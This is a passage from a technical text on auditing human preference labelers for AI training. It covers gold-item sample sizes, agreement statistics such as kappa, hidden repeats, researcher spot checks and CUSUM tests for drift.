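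Suppose an auditor wants to tell a fully careful labeler from one who guesses half the time, with the same error rates as before. On items with p = 0.95, the careful labeler would score 95% and the other 72.5%, and the auditor needs about 15 gold items. (The normal approximation gives 11, but it is unreliable when misses are this rare.) On items with p = 0.65, they would score 65% and 57.5%, and the auditor needs about 256.

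Ordinary comparisons are often closer to the second kind. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same effort model to study how well any auditor could assess a labeler from a random sample of her work. They assumed the auditor knows exactly what share of people would prefer each answer, and calculated the smallest possible total of the two kinds of mistake for four preference datasets. In three of them, the auditor needed 100 to 500 comparisons to reduce that total to a reasonable level. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner.

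The shares were partly estimated with reward models, so the numbers are approximate, but the calculation still explains why gold items need to be selected rather than drawn at random. If each labeler makes 1,000 comparisons a week, an auditor using a random sample would have to check a few hundred per labeler. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that a company able to afford experts for that much checking could have them do the labeling instead.

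### What the tests cost

If 40 labelers each judge 1,000 items a week and 5% of the items are gold, the team pays for 2,000 judgments a week that yield no new labels, as many as two labelers make in that time. At CrowdFlower's default of 20%, it would pay for 8,000, as many as eight labelers make.

More gold gives better estimates of the labelers and leaves fewer labels to train on, so there should be a best amount in between. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked it out for people who estimate quantities such as prices. In their simplest model, each person has a constant bias (she guesses everything too low, say) plus random error. The researchers measure each person's bias on k gold questions, subtract it from her other answers, and average the results across people. If everyone answers ℓ questions in total, the average squared error of the final estimates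 is proportional to

(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

Adding gold items shrinks the numerator of the fraction, because the biases are better known, but it also shrinks the denominator, because fewer answers go to the real questions. The error is lowest when the number of gold items, k, is about √ℓ, where ℓ is the total number of questions a person answers. Someone who answers 100 questions should get about 10 gold ones (10%), and someone who answers 1,000 should get about 32 (3%). If people also differ in how erratic they are, the best number rises to about √(3ℓ), or 55 in 1,000.

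With about 31 gold items among 1,000 questions, the final estimates are as accurate as 938 answers would give if everyone's bias were known in advance. About half of that 62-answer loss is the gold questions themselves, and the rest comes from the remaining uncertainty about each person's bias.

The rule worked fairly well on two real datasets. In one, 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household items, and in the other, 386 people predicted the winning margins of 245 American football games. The best number of gold questions was close to the rule's prediction for football and somewhat above it for prices, though using the predicted number for prices did little harm.

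The researchers also studied a method that needs less gold because it scores people partly on how well they agree with one another. If 400 people each answer 50 questions from a set of 400, the best number of gold questions per person is, in theory, two or three instead of seven. But the method relies on the statistical model being right. When the researchers simulated biased people but analyzed their answers as though they were unbiased, the best amount of gold rose to almost half of all questions, and the results were still worse than with the simpler method. Every student in the price dataset, for example, guessed too low on average, and comparing them with one another would not have revealed this bias.

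The square-root rule can mislead auditors of preference work. It is meant for estimates of quantities, not choices between two answers, and it is designed to make the combined answer accurate, which one badly measured person does little to harm. Deciding whether to keep a particular labeler takes more evidence. For someone who has made 840 labels, the rule suggests 29 gold items, which give about a 68% chance of catching a labeler at 70%. Using 42 gold items raises that chance to 80%, but the rule doesn't reach 42 until the labeler has made 1,764 labels.

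### Using the rest of the pool

An auditor can get more out of a short test by taking other labelers' records into account. If the pool's accuracy averages 85% and seldom falls below 75%, a newcomer who scores 14 out of 20 has probably been somewhat unlucky. Statisticians call the resulting adjustment shrinkage, because it pulls each person's estimate toward the average:

estimate = (correct answers + m × pool average) / (gold items + m)

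Here m is the weight given to the pool's average, measured in gold items. It is commonly set to μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1, where μ is the pool's average accuracy and σ is the standard deviation of true accuracy between labelers. With an average of 85% and a standard deviation of 5 points, m is 50. The newcomer's estimate is then (14 + 42.5)/70, or about 81% instead of 70%. If she goes on to get 140 right out of 200, the estimate falls to 73%, because her own record now outweighs the pool's.

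Shrinkage protects good labelers from unlucky starts, but it also makes a bad newcomer look better than she is until she has answered more gold items. The size of the effect depends on how widely true accuracy varies across the pool. If the standard deviation is 10 points, m is only about 12 and the same 14 out of 20 gives an estimate of 76%. The auditor has to use the spread of true accuracy rather than of raw scores, because raw scores on 20 items vary by about 8 points through luck alone. The calculation also assumes that the pool's average is a sensible starting point for everyone, which is harder to defend for a labeler recruited from a different country or for a different specialty.

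*Cheaper and Better* (2015), a study of how to choose labelers, penalizes uncertainty about a labeler's reliability more heavily, so a newcomer with few gold items ranks below a veteran with the same score. In a simulation with 31 labelers, 1,000 two-option items and 10 gold questions, its method chose fewer than ten labelers and got more accurate combined answers than a method that spent its whole budget on the top scorers. However, the simulated labelers were right only about 53% of the time on average. The uncertainty penalty makes sense when most labelers barely beat chance, but much less sense when they have passed a screening.

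### Testing doubtful labelers more

Giving every labeler the same share of gold items wastes them on people whose accuracy is already well established. The system Scale AI ran for OpenAI in 2019 varied the share according to its confidence in each freelancer. Bragg and colleagues had earlier worked out how a program could learn such a policy.

At each step, the program gives the labeler a gold question or an ordinary one, or replaces her. It gains one point for each correct ordinary label and loses points for each wrong one, with the penalty set so that a labeler at exactly the target accuracy averages zero. For a target of 75%, a wrong label loses three points. The program assumes that labelers are either skilled or unskilled, and that any of them may at some point stop trying and start guessing. It begins with fixed-rate testing, uses the results to estimate how common each type is and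 how often people lapse or leave, and then switches to its own policy.

In the main simulations, skilled labelers were right about 90% of the time and unskilled ones about 60%. If half the pool is skilled, four correct gold answers in a row raise the chance that a newcomer is skilled from 50% to 84%. One miss then lowers it to 56%, since an unskilled labeler is four times as likely to miss. (This calculation ignores lapses and differences within each type.) The program learned a policy that reflects the greater weight of a miss. It tested new labelers at the start, then gave roughly one gold question in six, and added more as soon as someone missed one.

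When Bragg and colleagues set the chance of a lapse to zero, the best policy was to do all the testing at the start. They argue for continued testing only because labelers can get worse, so a team that saw no sign of this could cut its gold rate sharply after the first few hundred labels.

They also tried the program on three sets of recorded answers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The labelers' task was to match names in sentences to the right Wikipedia entries. Each method had the same budget of questions and aimed for 85% accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of each method's labels, with the number of labels in brackets.

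| Dataset | Adaptive testing | Seven gold questions at the start | No testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinWiki | 90.8% (2,656) | 87.5% (2,895) | 79.8% (3,857) |
| Rajpal | 87.7% (6,867) | 86.8% (7,629) | 84.9% (8,885) |
| LinTag | 79.6% (1,253) | 78.4% (2,842) | 76.3% (3,999) |

The paper's headline result is that adaptive testing earned up to 111% more points than common policies. That figure comes from LinWiki, where adaptive testing was 3.3 percentage points more accurate than the fixed test. The 111% looks so large because, at an accuracy target of 85%, each wrong label cancels between five and six correct ones. LinWiki also had some poor labelers who answered many questions, whereas poor labelers in the other two datasets tended to leave early on their own.

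The fixed test was also a weak comparison. It dismissed anyone who missed more than one of seven questions, a rule that fails 28% of labelers who are 85% accurate and passes a third of those who are 70% accurate. The recorded answers had no times attached, so the researchers shuffled them and assumed that nobody got worse. The real data therefore support using adaptive testing to sort newcomers, but only the simulations support using it to catch people who get worse.

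A team can get some of the benefit without a learning program. Suppose gold items make up 2% of the work for 36 of 40 labelers, who have good records, and 15% for the other four, who are new or doubtful. At 1,000 items each per week, the total is 1,320 gold items instead of the 2,000 needed for a flat 5%. The four new or doubtful labelers reach 42 gold items after 280 comparisons, or a day and a half. The other 36 need 2,100 comparisons, or more than two weeks, so if one of them becomes careless, the auditor will find out later than under the flat rate.

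## Shared items, repeated items and researcher spot checks

Many of the pairs that preference labelers judge are too close for anyone to fix an answer in advance. To check how a labeler handles these pairs, an auditor can compare the labeler's choices with a colleague's, a researcher's, or the labeler's own from an earlier day. Each comparison produces an agreement rate, and the same rate can mean quite different things.

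### Raw agreement and kappa

Suppose Ana and Ben answer the same 100 comparisons, and so do Carla and Dev. Each pair agrees on 76 of them. But Ana and Ben each choose the left-hand answer 50 times, while Carla and Dev each choose it 80 times.

| | Ana and Ben | Carla and Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose left | 38 | 68 |
| Both chose right | 38 | 8 |
| They chose differently | 24 | 24 |
| Raw agreement | 76% | 76% |
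| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 68% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.25 |

Cohen's kappa is a common way to correct for chance. If a is the raw agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

To find e, the auditor multiplies the two people's rates for each option and adds the results. For Carla and Dev, that is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. They reached a quarter of the agreement possible beyond chance, while Ana and Ben reached about half.

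When software randomizes which answer appears on the left, careful labelers choose each side about half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa is 2a − 1, where a is the observed agreement rate. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45.

Kappa corrects for labelers' habits only if they show up in how the auditor records the answers. Suppose two labelers don't read anything and each independently pick the longer answer 80% of the time. They will agree on 68% of comparisons. If the auditor records their choices as left or right, each chose left about half the time, so kappa is 0.36 and they seem to share some judgment. If she records the same choices as longer or shorter, kappa is 0. Calculating kappa both ways is worthwhile, though a low value in the second version doesn't prove that labelers took a shortcut, because longer answers are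 sometimes better.

Kappa is also hard to interpret when one answer is rare. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) had two experienced researchers mark 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate. The two agreed 88% of the time. But both found most uses acceptable, so they would have agreed about 85% of the time by chance, and kappa was only 0.18. Another correction, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.86 for the same labels. The counts are easier to interpret than either figure. One researcher marked 91 uses as annoying and the other marked 66, but only 19 uses were marked by both. An auditor who asks labelers to flag harmful answers, which may also be rare, should look at the counts too.

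### What shared items can show

The effort model from the earlier sections shows how agreement between colleagues depends on their care. If two labelers judge properly on shares θ₁ and θ₂ of the comparisons and guess on the rest, and a share p of careful labelers prefer answer A, the two will agree with probability

1/2 + 2θ₁θ₂(p − 1/2)²

On a pair where 90% of careful labelers prefer the same answer, two careful labelers agree 82% of the time. A careful labeler and one who guesses half the time agree 66% of the time. On a closer pair, where 75% of careful labelers prefer the same answer, the rates are 62.5% and 56%, a gap too small to notice without several hundred shared items.

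The formula treats both labelers alike, so a low agreement rate between two people does not identify the careless one. The auditor has to check how often each agrees with other colleagues. She can also compare a labeler with the majority of a larger group. If nine careful colleagues answer the closer pair, their majority will choose the more popular answer 95% of the time. A careful labeler then agrees with the majority 73% of the time and the half-time guesser 61%, roughly double the gap from comparing each with a single colleague. In a 2022 project on training models to criticize summaries, OpenAI generally shared 5% of tasks among ten labelers, which is enough for this kind of comparison. Ten answers also show roughly how the labels are distributed, so the auditor can distinguish a labeler who often disagrees with all nine others from one who is often in the minority of a six-to-four split.

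Shared items don't show whether the whole group is wrong. In OpenAI's 2019 project, labelers agreed with one another more than with the researchers, so shared items alone would have overstated the quality of their work. A labeler who understands the instructions better than her colleagues would also look worse than them on shared items, because her answers would differ from theirs.

An auditor also cannot give several labelers the same item when each labeler produces her own. In Anthropic's 2022 campaign, each labeler held her own conversations with the model, so no two people faced the same comparison. A company can ask reviewers to judge the finished conversations, but Anthropic found that metrics based on reviewers agreed poorly with its researchers' own spot checks. A reviewer may have to guess what the labeler wanted from an open-ended conversation, while the labeler knew this when she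 made her choice.

### OpenAI's summary project

The best-documented system of shared items and researcher checks comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which followed OpenAI's 2019 work. The researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They knew that labelers in the earlier project had rewarded something other than what the researchers wanted, and designed the new labeling campaign to prevent this.

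The researchers began by making many comparisons themselves. They hired a few labelers to do the same, discussed the disagreements and then wrote instructions for a larger group. New recruits went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. After some of the comparisons, recruits immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept recruits who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

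In the main work, labelers first read each summary without the original post and wrote down what they thought it meant. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first. They then compared two summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was better.

Most comparisons went to a single labeler, but 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used agreement on these as "crude measures of quality" and showed labelers the cases on which they had disagreed. At 1,000 comparisons a week, a 15% share gives 150 shared items, enough to measure a labeler's agreement to within about 7 percentage points. Unlike gold items, shared items also improve the training data. When three labelers had answered the same comparison, their most common answer matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time,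 compared with 72% for a single label. The researchers still usually collected one label per comparison because they wanted more comparisons.

From time to time the researchers did the labelers' task themselves and calculated how often each labeler agreed with them. Some labelers may report high confidence more readily than others, so the researchers also used these results to find the confidence level above which each labeler could be expected to agree with them 80% of the time. They compared candidate reward models only on labels above these thresholds.

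A personal threshold takes a lot of relabeling to estimate well. If a researcher redid ten comparisons that a labeler was highly confident about and agreed with her on eight, her true agreement rate could be anywhere from 49% to 94%. Thresholds this rough are tolerable for selecting test data, where one labeler's error matters little, but they would be a poor reason to dismiss someone.

Labelers could discuss difficult comparisons with the researchers and one another in a shared chat room. The researchers also held office hours and sometimes made video calls to individual labelers to go through disagreements. They dismissed the lowest performers, although excluding the labels of people with poor agreement did not improve the reward model. Most batches also contained a fixed type of comparison for detecting drift (see the next section).

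The agreement rates below exclude comparisons where either person was indifferent, so chance agreement is about 50%. The margins are one standard error.

| Who agreed | Comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers with researchers | Two summaries by the same early model | 77% ± 2 |
| Researchers with one another | Two summaries by the same early model | 73% ± 4 |
| Labelers with researchers | Training data, weighted by each labeler's volume | 73% ± 3 |
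| Labelers with one another | Training data | 72% |
| Researchers with one another | The hardest type | about 65% |
| Researchers with one another | The easiest type | about 80% |
| Researchers with one another | Cases they had discussed | about 95% |

The first two rows show that labelers agreed with researchers much more than in 2019, and about as much as researchers agreed with each other. The 4-point difference between the rows is smaller than its standard error, so it doesn't show that labelers agreed with researchers more than researchers did with each other. In 2019, labelers chose among four summaries, so the raw agreement rates aren't comparable, but kappa adjusts for the number of options if each is equally likely by chance. Kappa between labelers and a researcher rose from about 0.17 in 2019 to 0.54 in 2020, while kappa between researchers was 0.48 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020.

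Shared items and relabeling don't fully explain the labelers' agreement with the researchers, because the researchers made several other changes at the same time. They trained labelers more closely, stayed in contact with them and collected labels in large batches. Labelers also had to agree with the researchers to stay on the project, so agreement rose through selection as well as training.

### When the researchers disagree

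Labelers' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% to 85%, depending on the labeler and the type of comparison. An auditor who saw only a 65% score could not tell whether the labeler was careless or had been given the hardest comparisons, on which the researchers agreed with each other at about the same rate. Labelers can be ranked fairly only on the same items, or at least the same types of item.

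Disagreement among the researchers also limits how high a labeler can score. Suppose every comparison has an answer that the researchers would settle on after discussion, and each researcher working alone finds it with probability q. If their mistakes are independent, two researchers agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement rate of 73% implies that q is about 84%. A labeler who always found the settled answer would therefore match a single researcher only 84% of the time, while someone clicking at random would match the researcher 50% of the time. This leaves a range of 34 points for labelers' scores, compared with 50 points on gold items with certain answers.

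The earlier example's labelers, with 85% and 70% accuracy, would match one researcher's choices about 74% and 64% of the time. Because this gap is narrower, the auditor would need about 123 comparisons to tell the labelers apart, instead of 42 gold items.

The researchers can recover much of this by discussing the comparisons before they score any labelers. If two researchers agree 95% of the time after discussion, q rises to about 97% and the number of comparisons falls to about 50. These figures are probably optimistic, because people sometimes give way to a colleague in discussion without being convinced. Even so, 50 answers that the researchers have discussed are likely to be a better test than 50 that one researcher gave quickly and alone.

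Some disagreement would remain after any amount of discussion because people want different things from an answer. The calculation counts this disagreement as error, so a labeler whose preferences differ from the researchers' will score badly however carefully she reads.

### One hundred tasks for everyone

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) avoided the problem of unequal items when training WebGPT, an OpenAI model that searched the web and answered questions with references. They completed about 100 comparison tasks themselves and had every labeler do the same ones. Labelers agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with one another 73% of the time.

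These rates look almost the same as those in the summary project, but the two projects counted ties differently. WebGPT counted half an agreement when one person thought the answers equally good and the other preferred one. Suppose two people agree on 60 of 100 comparisons, choose opposite answers on 20, and on the other 20 only one of them has a preference. WebGPT's rule gives 70% agreement, while leaving out the undecided cases, as Stiennon and colleagues did, gives 75%. If the rule changed partway through a labeling campaign, researchers could easily mistake the shift in the agreement rate for a change in the labelers.

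Giving labelers a common set of tasks makes their scores comparable, but with only 100 tasks, a score of 74% is uncertain by about 9 points either way. Each comparison took about ten minutes because the labelers checked whether each claim in an answer had support, so 100 comparisons took a labeler nearly 17 hours. A longer test would have been hard to justify for someone who might not stay.

Nakano and colleagues had 56 contractors for comparisons and for writing example answers, and the top five provided about half of the data. In a pool like that, an average that counts every labeler equally can be misleading. If the top five agree with the researchers 65% of the time and the other 51 agree 75% of the time, the simple average is 74%, but the average weighted by each labeler's share of the data is about 70%. The auditor should therefore focus on the labelers who provide the most data.

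### Hidden repeats

Hidden repeats test whether a labeler agrees with her own earlier choices, so it doesn't matter whether her preferences are unusual. If she chooses the other answer the second time, at least one of her choices was a slip, a guess or a close call.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, the study that estimated how many comparisons an expert would have to check, Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed this as an alternative to expert review. They start from the same effort model, with θ as the labeler's share of careful judgments. When she guesses, her two answers match half the time. When she is careful, they still differ with probability δ/2, because people aren't perfectly consistent. The chance that her answers match is

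1/2 + θ(1 − δ)/2

If δ is 0.1, a fully careful labeler gives the same answer to a repeated item 95% of the time, and one who guesses half the time does so 72.5% of the time. About 15 repeats are enough to tell them apart. For expert review, the researchers derive a similar formula that replaces 1 − δ with the agreement between the labeler's and the expert's preferences. On pairs where three-quarters of people prefer the same answer, and the expert's preference is no stronger than theirs, the careful labeler agrees with the expert 62.5% of the time and the half-time guesser 56% of the time. Telling them apart would take nearly 380 comparisons.

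Liu, Wang and colleagues also calculated error rates for two preference datasets. Over a wide range of sample sizes, repeats gave fewer errors than even an ideal expert review could, and the advantage was greatest where most pairs were close. But they assumed the values of δ, and the result depends heavily on δ being small. They also used the same δ for every comparison. Even a careful labeler who finds two answers about equally good may well choose differently on another day, so δ is probably higher for close pairs. If it is 0.4, the number of repeats needed rises from 15 to about 50. That is still far better than expert review, but it would mean that a fully careful labeler agrees with herself only 80% of the time.

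The formula also assumes that a labeler who is careful with a comparison the first time is careful with it the second time too. If her care the second time is instead independent of her care the first time, her answers match more often than chance only when she is careful both times, and θ in the formula becomes θ². Someone who guesses half the time would then repeat herself only 61% of the time (with δ at 0.1). This makes carelessness easier to detect, but an auditor who estimated her effort with the original formula would conclude that she judges only a quarter of the comparisons carefully.

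Zamaraeva and colleagues offer some evidence of how consistently careful people label. In each of two batches, they took 40 items from early in each researcher's queue and showed them again later under new identifiers, which made 80 hidden repeats per person. One researcher gave the same label 76% of the time and the other 84%. Both co-wrote the paper, had years of experience in the field and had good reason to take the work seriously. With 80 repeats, each figure has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points. The researchers were also reacting to single phrases and had more than two labels to choose from, so the rates don't carry over directly to preference work. They still suggest that an auditor shouldn't expect 95% consistency. An auditor can set a fairer standard by giving the same kind of repeats to a few trusted labelers.

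The two researchers agreed with each other on 73.6% of the items, not much less often than the less consistent one agreed with their own earlier labels. But on which uses were annoying, they agreed with each other far less than each agreed with their own earlier labels. Some of their disagreement was therefore a stable difference in taste, and it took both shared and repeated items to reveal it. For the same reason, repeats can help distinguish honest dissent from carelessness, as a later section discusses.

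A repeated item tests a labeler's consistency only if she has forgotten the first showing. If she remembers it, she may just give the same answer again. Auditors can reduce this risk by leaving a longer gap and not repeating memorable prompts, but her standards may change during a long gap, so a mismatch may reflect drift rather than a lack of care.

A labeler with a fixed bad habit will pass a check that uses repeated items. Someone who always chooses the longer answer makes the same choice every time, and so looks more reliable than a colleague who reads both answers and finds them close. Swapping the left and right answers on the repeat exposes a labeler who always clicks left, because her agreement with herself drops from 100% to zero. Swapping doesn't expose the labeler who always chooses the longer answer, and it can miss one who copies a chatbot's verdict, since the chatbot may give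 the same verdict twice.

### Random and targeted spot checks

A researcher usually has to look at the work to find habits like these. He can make the comparison himself before he sees the labeler's choice, so that her answer doesn't influence his, as in the summary project. Or he can read what she submitted and judge whether it makes sense. Reading is quicker but of little use if she only clicked on a choice. Written reasons, or interpretations like those labelers wrote in the summary project, give him something to assess.

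*VQA Therapy* (Chen, Anjum and Gurari, 2023) combined random checks with targeted ones. Twenty workers read questions about photographs and outlined the part of each photograph that supported a given answer. During the first three days, the researchers inspected ten random tasks from each worker at least three times and sent feedback. Twelve workers had no problems at the first inspection, 18 had none at the second, and all 20 had none at the third. The researchers kept monitoring the eight who had made mistakes at first.

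Ten tasks are enough to catch a worker who has misunderstood the instructions, but not one who makes occasional mistakes. If a worker gets one task in ten wrong, a random sample of ten will contain no mistakes 35% of the time. Three such samples in a row would all be free of mistakes only 4% of the time, if the worker's error rate stayed the same.

After the first days, the researchers also let the data tell them whom to inspect. They looked at ten or more recent tasks from any worker who

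- gave certain unusual answers, such as marking the supplied answer as wrong, more than 1.25 times as often as the average worker;
- spent less than a minute on the average task, when the median in a pilot had been about two and a half minutes; or
- used fewer than five points to draw the average outline.

Random reviews continued throughout the 26 days of the project, though Chen and colleagues hardly noticed any problems after the first week.

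The first two triggers would also work in preference campaigns. An auditor could look for labelers who often call the answers equal, usually choose the left-hand one, or finish long comparisons in seconds. But a threshold fixed at a multiple of the average, such as 1.25, flags too many people with short records. If the pool calls 8% of comparisons equal, a typical labeler has an 18% chance of exceeding 10% in her first 100 comparisons, but only about a 1% chance over 1,000. The auditor can allow for this by setting a higher threshold for labelers who have done fewer comparisons.

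An unusual pattern justifies a check but doesn't prove that the labeler is doing poor work. She may have received harder prompts or noticed something her colleagues miss, and a fast worker may know the subject. Targeted checks also miss labelers whose problems the auditor did not anticipate. For example, a labeler who skims at an ordinary pace and gives an ordinary mix of answers will never trigger a check.

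Random checks can find such a labeler, but they cover too little of each person's work to find her quickly. If a researcher can redo 200 comparisons a week and divides them equally among 40 labelers, each gets five, which is far too few to judge one person. Pooled, the 200 measure the whole group's agreement with him to within about 6 points. He could instead draw 100 at random from all the work and 25 from each of the four labelers with the most unusual patterns. His estimate for the group would be less precise, to within about 9 points, but he would learn more about the four people most likely to need attention. He has to leave the targeted sample out when he calculates the group's agreement rate, because it contains a larger share of doubtful work than the campaign as a whole.

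## Detecting drift over weeks and months

Suppose labelers choose the longer answer in 55% of comparisons in the first week of a campaign and in 65% ten weeks later. They may have come to value detail more. The policy's longer answers may have become more useful, so that the same labelers would have preferred them in the first week too. A researcher may have added a line to the instructions asking for complete answers. Or the pool of labelers may have changed. If 20 of 40 labelers leave and their replacements choose the longer answer 75% of the time, the overall rate rises from 55% to 65% even if no labeler's preferences change.

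*Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists labeler drift and unfamiliar policy outputs as separate problems. It suggests calibration tasks and periodic audits for drift, and collecting new data for unfamiliar outputs. The labels alone won't show which problem a campaign has, so the auditor first has to hold something constant. Having today's labelers judge some of the first week's comparisons rules out a change in the items. Recalculating the rates using only labelers who have been there throughout rules out a change in membership. A dated record of every edit is usually enough to check the instructions, because an edit affects everyone at about the same time.

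### When the answers improve

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes 14 weekly batches of preference comparisons collected by Meta, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first batch to 249,356 in the last. Labelers marked how much better their chosen answer was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. Over time, the share of near-ties rose sharply and the share of clear preferences fell.

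Touvron and colleagues attribute this to a better policy. Newer versions of Llama 2 wrote the answers, so labelers increasingly had to choose between two good ones. That probably explains much of the change, but the researchers also asked labelers to start with simple prompts and move on to complex ones. Conversations also grew longer, and the average example in the last batch was nearly twice as long as in the first. New labelers joined, and existing ones became faster with practice. A labeler who had learned to mark long comparisons "unsure" to save time would have shifted the figures in the same direction as a better policy.

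Agreement also falls when more of the pairs are near-ties. If labelers agree on 85% of clear pairs and 60% of near-ties, and near-ties grow from 20% to 50% of all pairs, overall agreement falls from 80% to 72.5%.

When labelers call more pairs near-ties than they did in the first week, the labelers may have changed, or the new prompts and answers may be responsible. Repeating a few hundred first-week comparisons in each later batch would help to separate these explanations. If labelers also call more of the repeated pairs near-ties, the labelers have changed. If the share of near-ties among those pairs stays the same, the new prompts and answers are responsible.

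Scores for single answers are even harder to track over time. In an early version of OpenAI's 2019 project, labelers rated answers from 1 to 10. Ziegler and colleagues found that these scores tended to drift during training because labelers adjusted to the policy's current output. A summary that earned an 8 when most were poor might earn a 6 once most were good. If labelers adjust completely, the average score stays the same however much the policy improves.

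Choosing between answers avoids much of this problem, because the labeler applies the same standard to both at the same time. But ratings of how much better one answer is, like those in the Llama 2 campaign, can still shift. "Significantly better" may mean something different to a labeler after three months of comparing answers of similar quality.

### Anchor comparisons

In their 2020 project on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues expected that labelers' criteria might shift gradually as new people joined and others gained experience. They worried that this could reduce labelers' agreement with the researchers or make some policies look better or worse than before.

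To guard against drift, they included the same type of comparison in most batches. Labelers compared a summary from the supervised baseline, a model trained to imitate human-written summaries but not yet trained on preferences, with the reference summary written by the Reddit post's author. The summaries could be new each time, so labelers could not rely on remembering their earlier answers. They measured how often labelers preferred one source to the other, and the rate stayed roughly constant, within noise.

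A stable preference rate on anchor comparisons is good evidence against a large shift across the whole pool, but smaller shifts are easy to miss. If labelers prefer the baseline 40% of the time and each batch contains 200 anchors, the rate for each batch has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change between two batches, the auditor would need about 1,500 anchors in each.

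An overall rate can also stay level while individual labelers change:

- If half the pool moves from 40% to 50% and the other half from 40% to 30%, the average is still 40%.
- If one labeler in 40 moves from 40% to 80%, the average rises by only one point.
- A labeler may become more tolerant of cautious medical advice without this having any effect on how she judges summaries of Reddit posts.

Auditors can deal with the first two problems by calculating the rate for each labeler. A labeler who answers five anchors a day will have answered 250 after ten weeks, enough to measure her rate to within about 6 percentage points, though by then much of her work is done. To deal with the third problem, auditors need several types of anchor, such as one that compares a short answer with a long one and another that compares a cautious answer with a direct one.

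The anchor must also stay the same. Stiennon and colleagues trained several versions of the supervised baseline, and their data include 5,404 comparisons of reference summaries with the first version and 12,779 with the second. If an auditor switches to a better baseline partway through, labelers should prefer the baseline more often, and the change will look like drift. If the labelers' standards rise at the same time, the two changes may cancel out. It is safer to save a large supply of answers from one model at the start and use only those.

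### The cumulative-sum test

Auditors can also track a labeler's answers to gold items over time. The earlier sample-size calculations were for a fixed block of answers, but a decline can begin on any day, so the auditor needs a test that updates with each answer. A standard one is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) credits to the statistician E. S. Page.

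Suppose a labeler gets 85% of gold items right, and the auditor wants to know if she falls to 70%. Her chance of a wrong answer would then double from 15% to 30%, and her chance of a right answer would fall from 85% to 70%. The test turns these ratios into points by taking their natural logarithms:

wrong answer: ln(0.30 / 0.15) = +0.693

right answer: ln(0.70 / 0.85) = −0.194

The auditor then keeps a running total for each labeler:

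1. Start at zero.
2. After each gold item, add 0.693 if the answer is wrong or subtract 0.194 if it is right.
3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches 4.

If the first five answers are wrong, right, right, wrong and wrong, the total after each answer is 0.69, 0.50, 0.31, 1.00 and 1.69. Four right answers in a row cancel one wrong answer, and six wrong answers in a row trigger an alarm if the total starts at zero. On average, the total rises whenever the labeler misses more than about 22% of items.

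The reset at zero prevents past good work from hiding a decline. Without it, the score of a labeler who stayed at 85% for 400 gold items would fall to about −24. If she then dropped to 70%, it would take nearly 400 more items to trigger the alarm.

The speed of the test depends on how much the total moves per item. At 70% accuracy it gains 0.072 on average, and at 85% it loses 0.061, before any reset. For an alarm level h, a standard approximation gives

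gold items needed to detect the fall ≈ (h + e^−h − 1) / 0.072

gold items between false alarms ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / 0.061

With h = 4, the test on average detects the fall after about 42 gold items and raises a false alarm about every 810 items. Both figures are a little too low because the formulas assume that the total lands exactly on 4, when it usually jumps past it. An auditor can get more accurate figures by simulating labelers.

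At 10 gold items a day, a labeler answers 42 items in a little over four working days and 810 in 81 working days, or about 16 weeks. One labeler would trigger a false alarm only about every 16 weeks, but 40 labelers answer 400 gold items a day between them, so the auditor will get one about every two days.

Raising the alarm level makes false alarms much rarer and slows detection only modestly. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows that, in general, the average time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the alarm level, while the delay in detecting a real change grows only about linearly.

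| Alarm level | Gold items to detect a fall to 70% | Working days | Gold items between false alarms, one labeler | Working days between false alarms, 40 labelers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 4 | 810 | 2 |
| 5 | 56 | 6 | 2,330 | 6 |
| 6 | 69 | 7 | 6,490 | 16 |

Level 4 may still be reasonable if an alarm only prompts a researcher to review some of the labeler's recent work, but level 6 is easier to defend if an alarm leads to suspension. The last time the total stood at zero is a good estimate of when the decline began, which helps the researcher decide which work to review.

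The test takes much longer to detect falls smaller than the one it was set for. At level 4, it takes about 72 gold items to detect a fall to 75% and about 175, or three and a half weeks, to detect a fall to 80%. It takes only about 15 if the labeler starts guessing at random. An auditor who cares about slow declines can run a second total set for a smaller fall, though this adds false alarms.

*A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart* (2016) describes a variation called a headstart, in which the total begins above zero. It suits a labeler who has just returned from retraining, because the auditor already has some reason to doubt her accuracy. If she is still at 70%, starting at 2 instead of 0 cuts the average detection time from 42 gold items to about 26. If she is back at 85%, the average wait for a false alarm falls only from about 810 items to 740.

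### Allowing for harder gold items

Hospitals use the same test to monitor failures in patient care, where cases also vary in difficulty. A surgeon who takes on sicker patients will have more deaths without being a worse surgeon. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a version that gives each patient their own probability of a bad outcome. An auditor can likewise give each gold item its own probability of error by estimating how often careful labelers miss it.

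In the test above, the fall from 85% to 70% multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by 2.43. Suppose a decline multiplies the odds by this amount on every item. The points then depend on the item:

| Careful labelers miss the item | Points for a wrong answer | Points for a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | +0.82 | −0.07 |
| 15% of the time | +0.69 | −0.19 |
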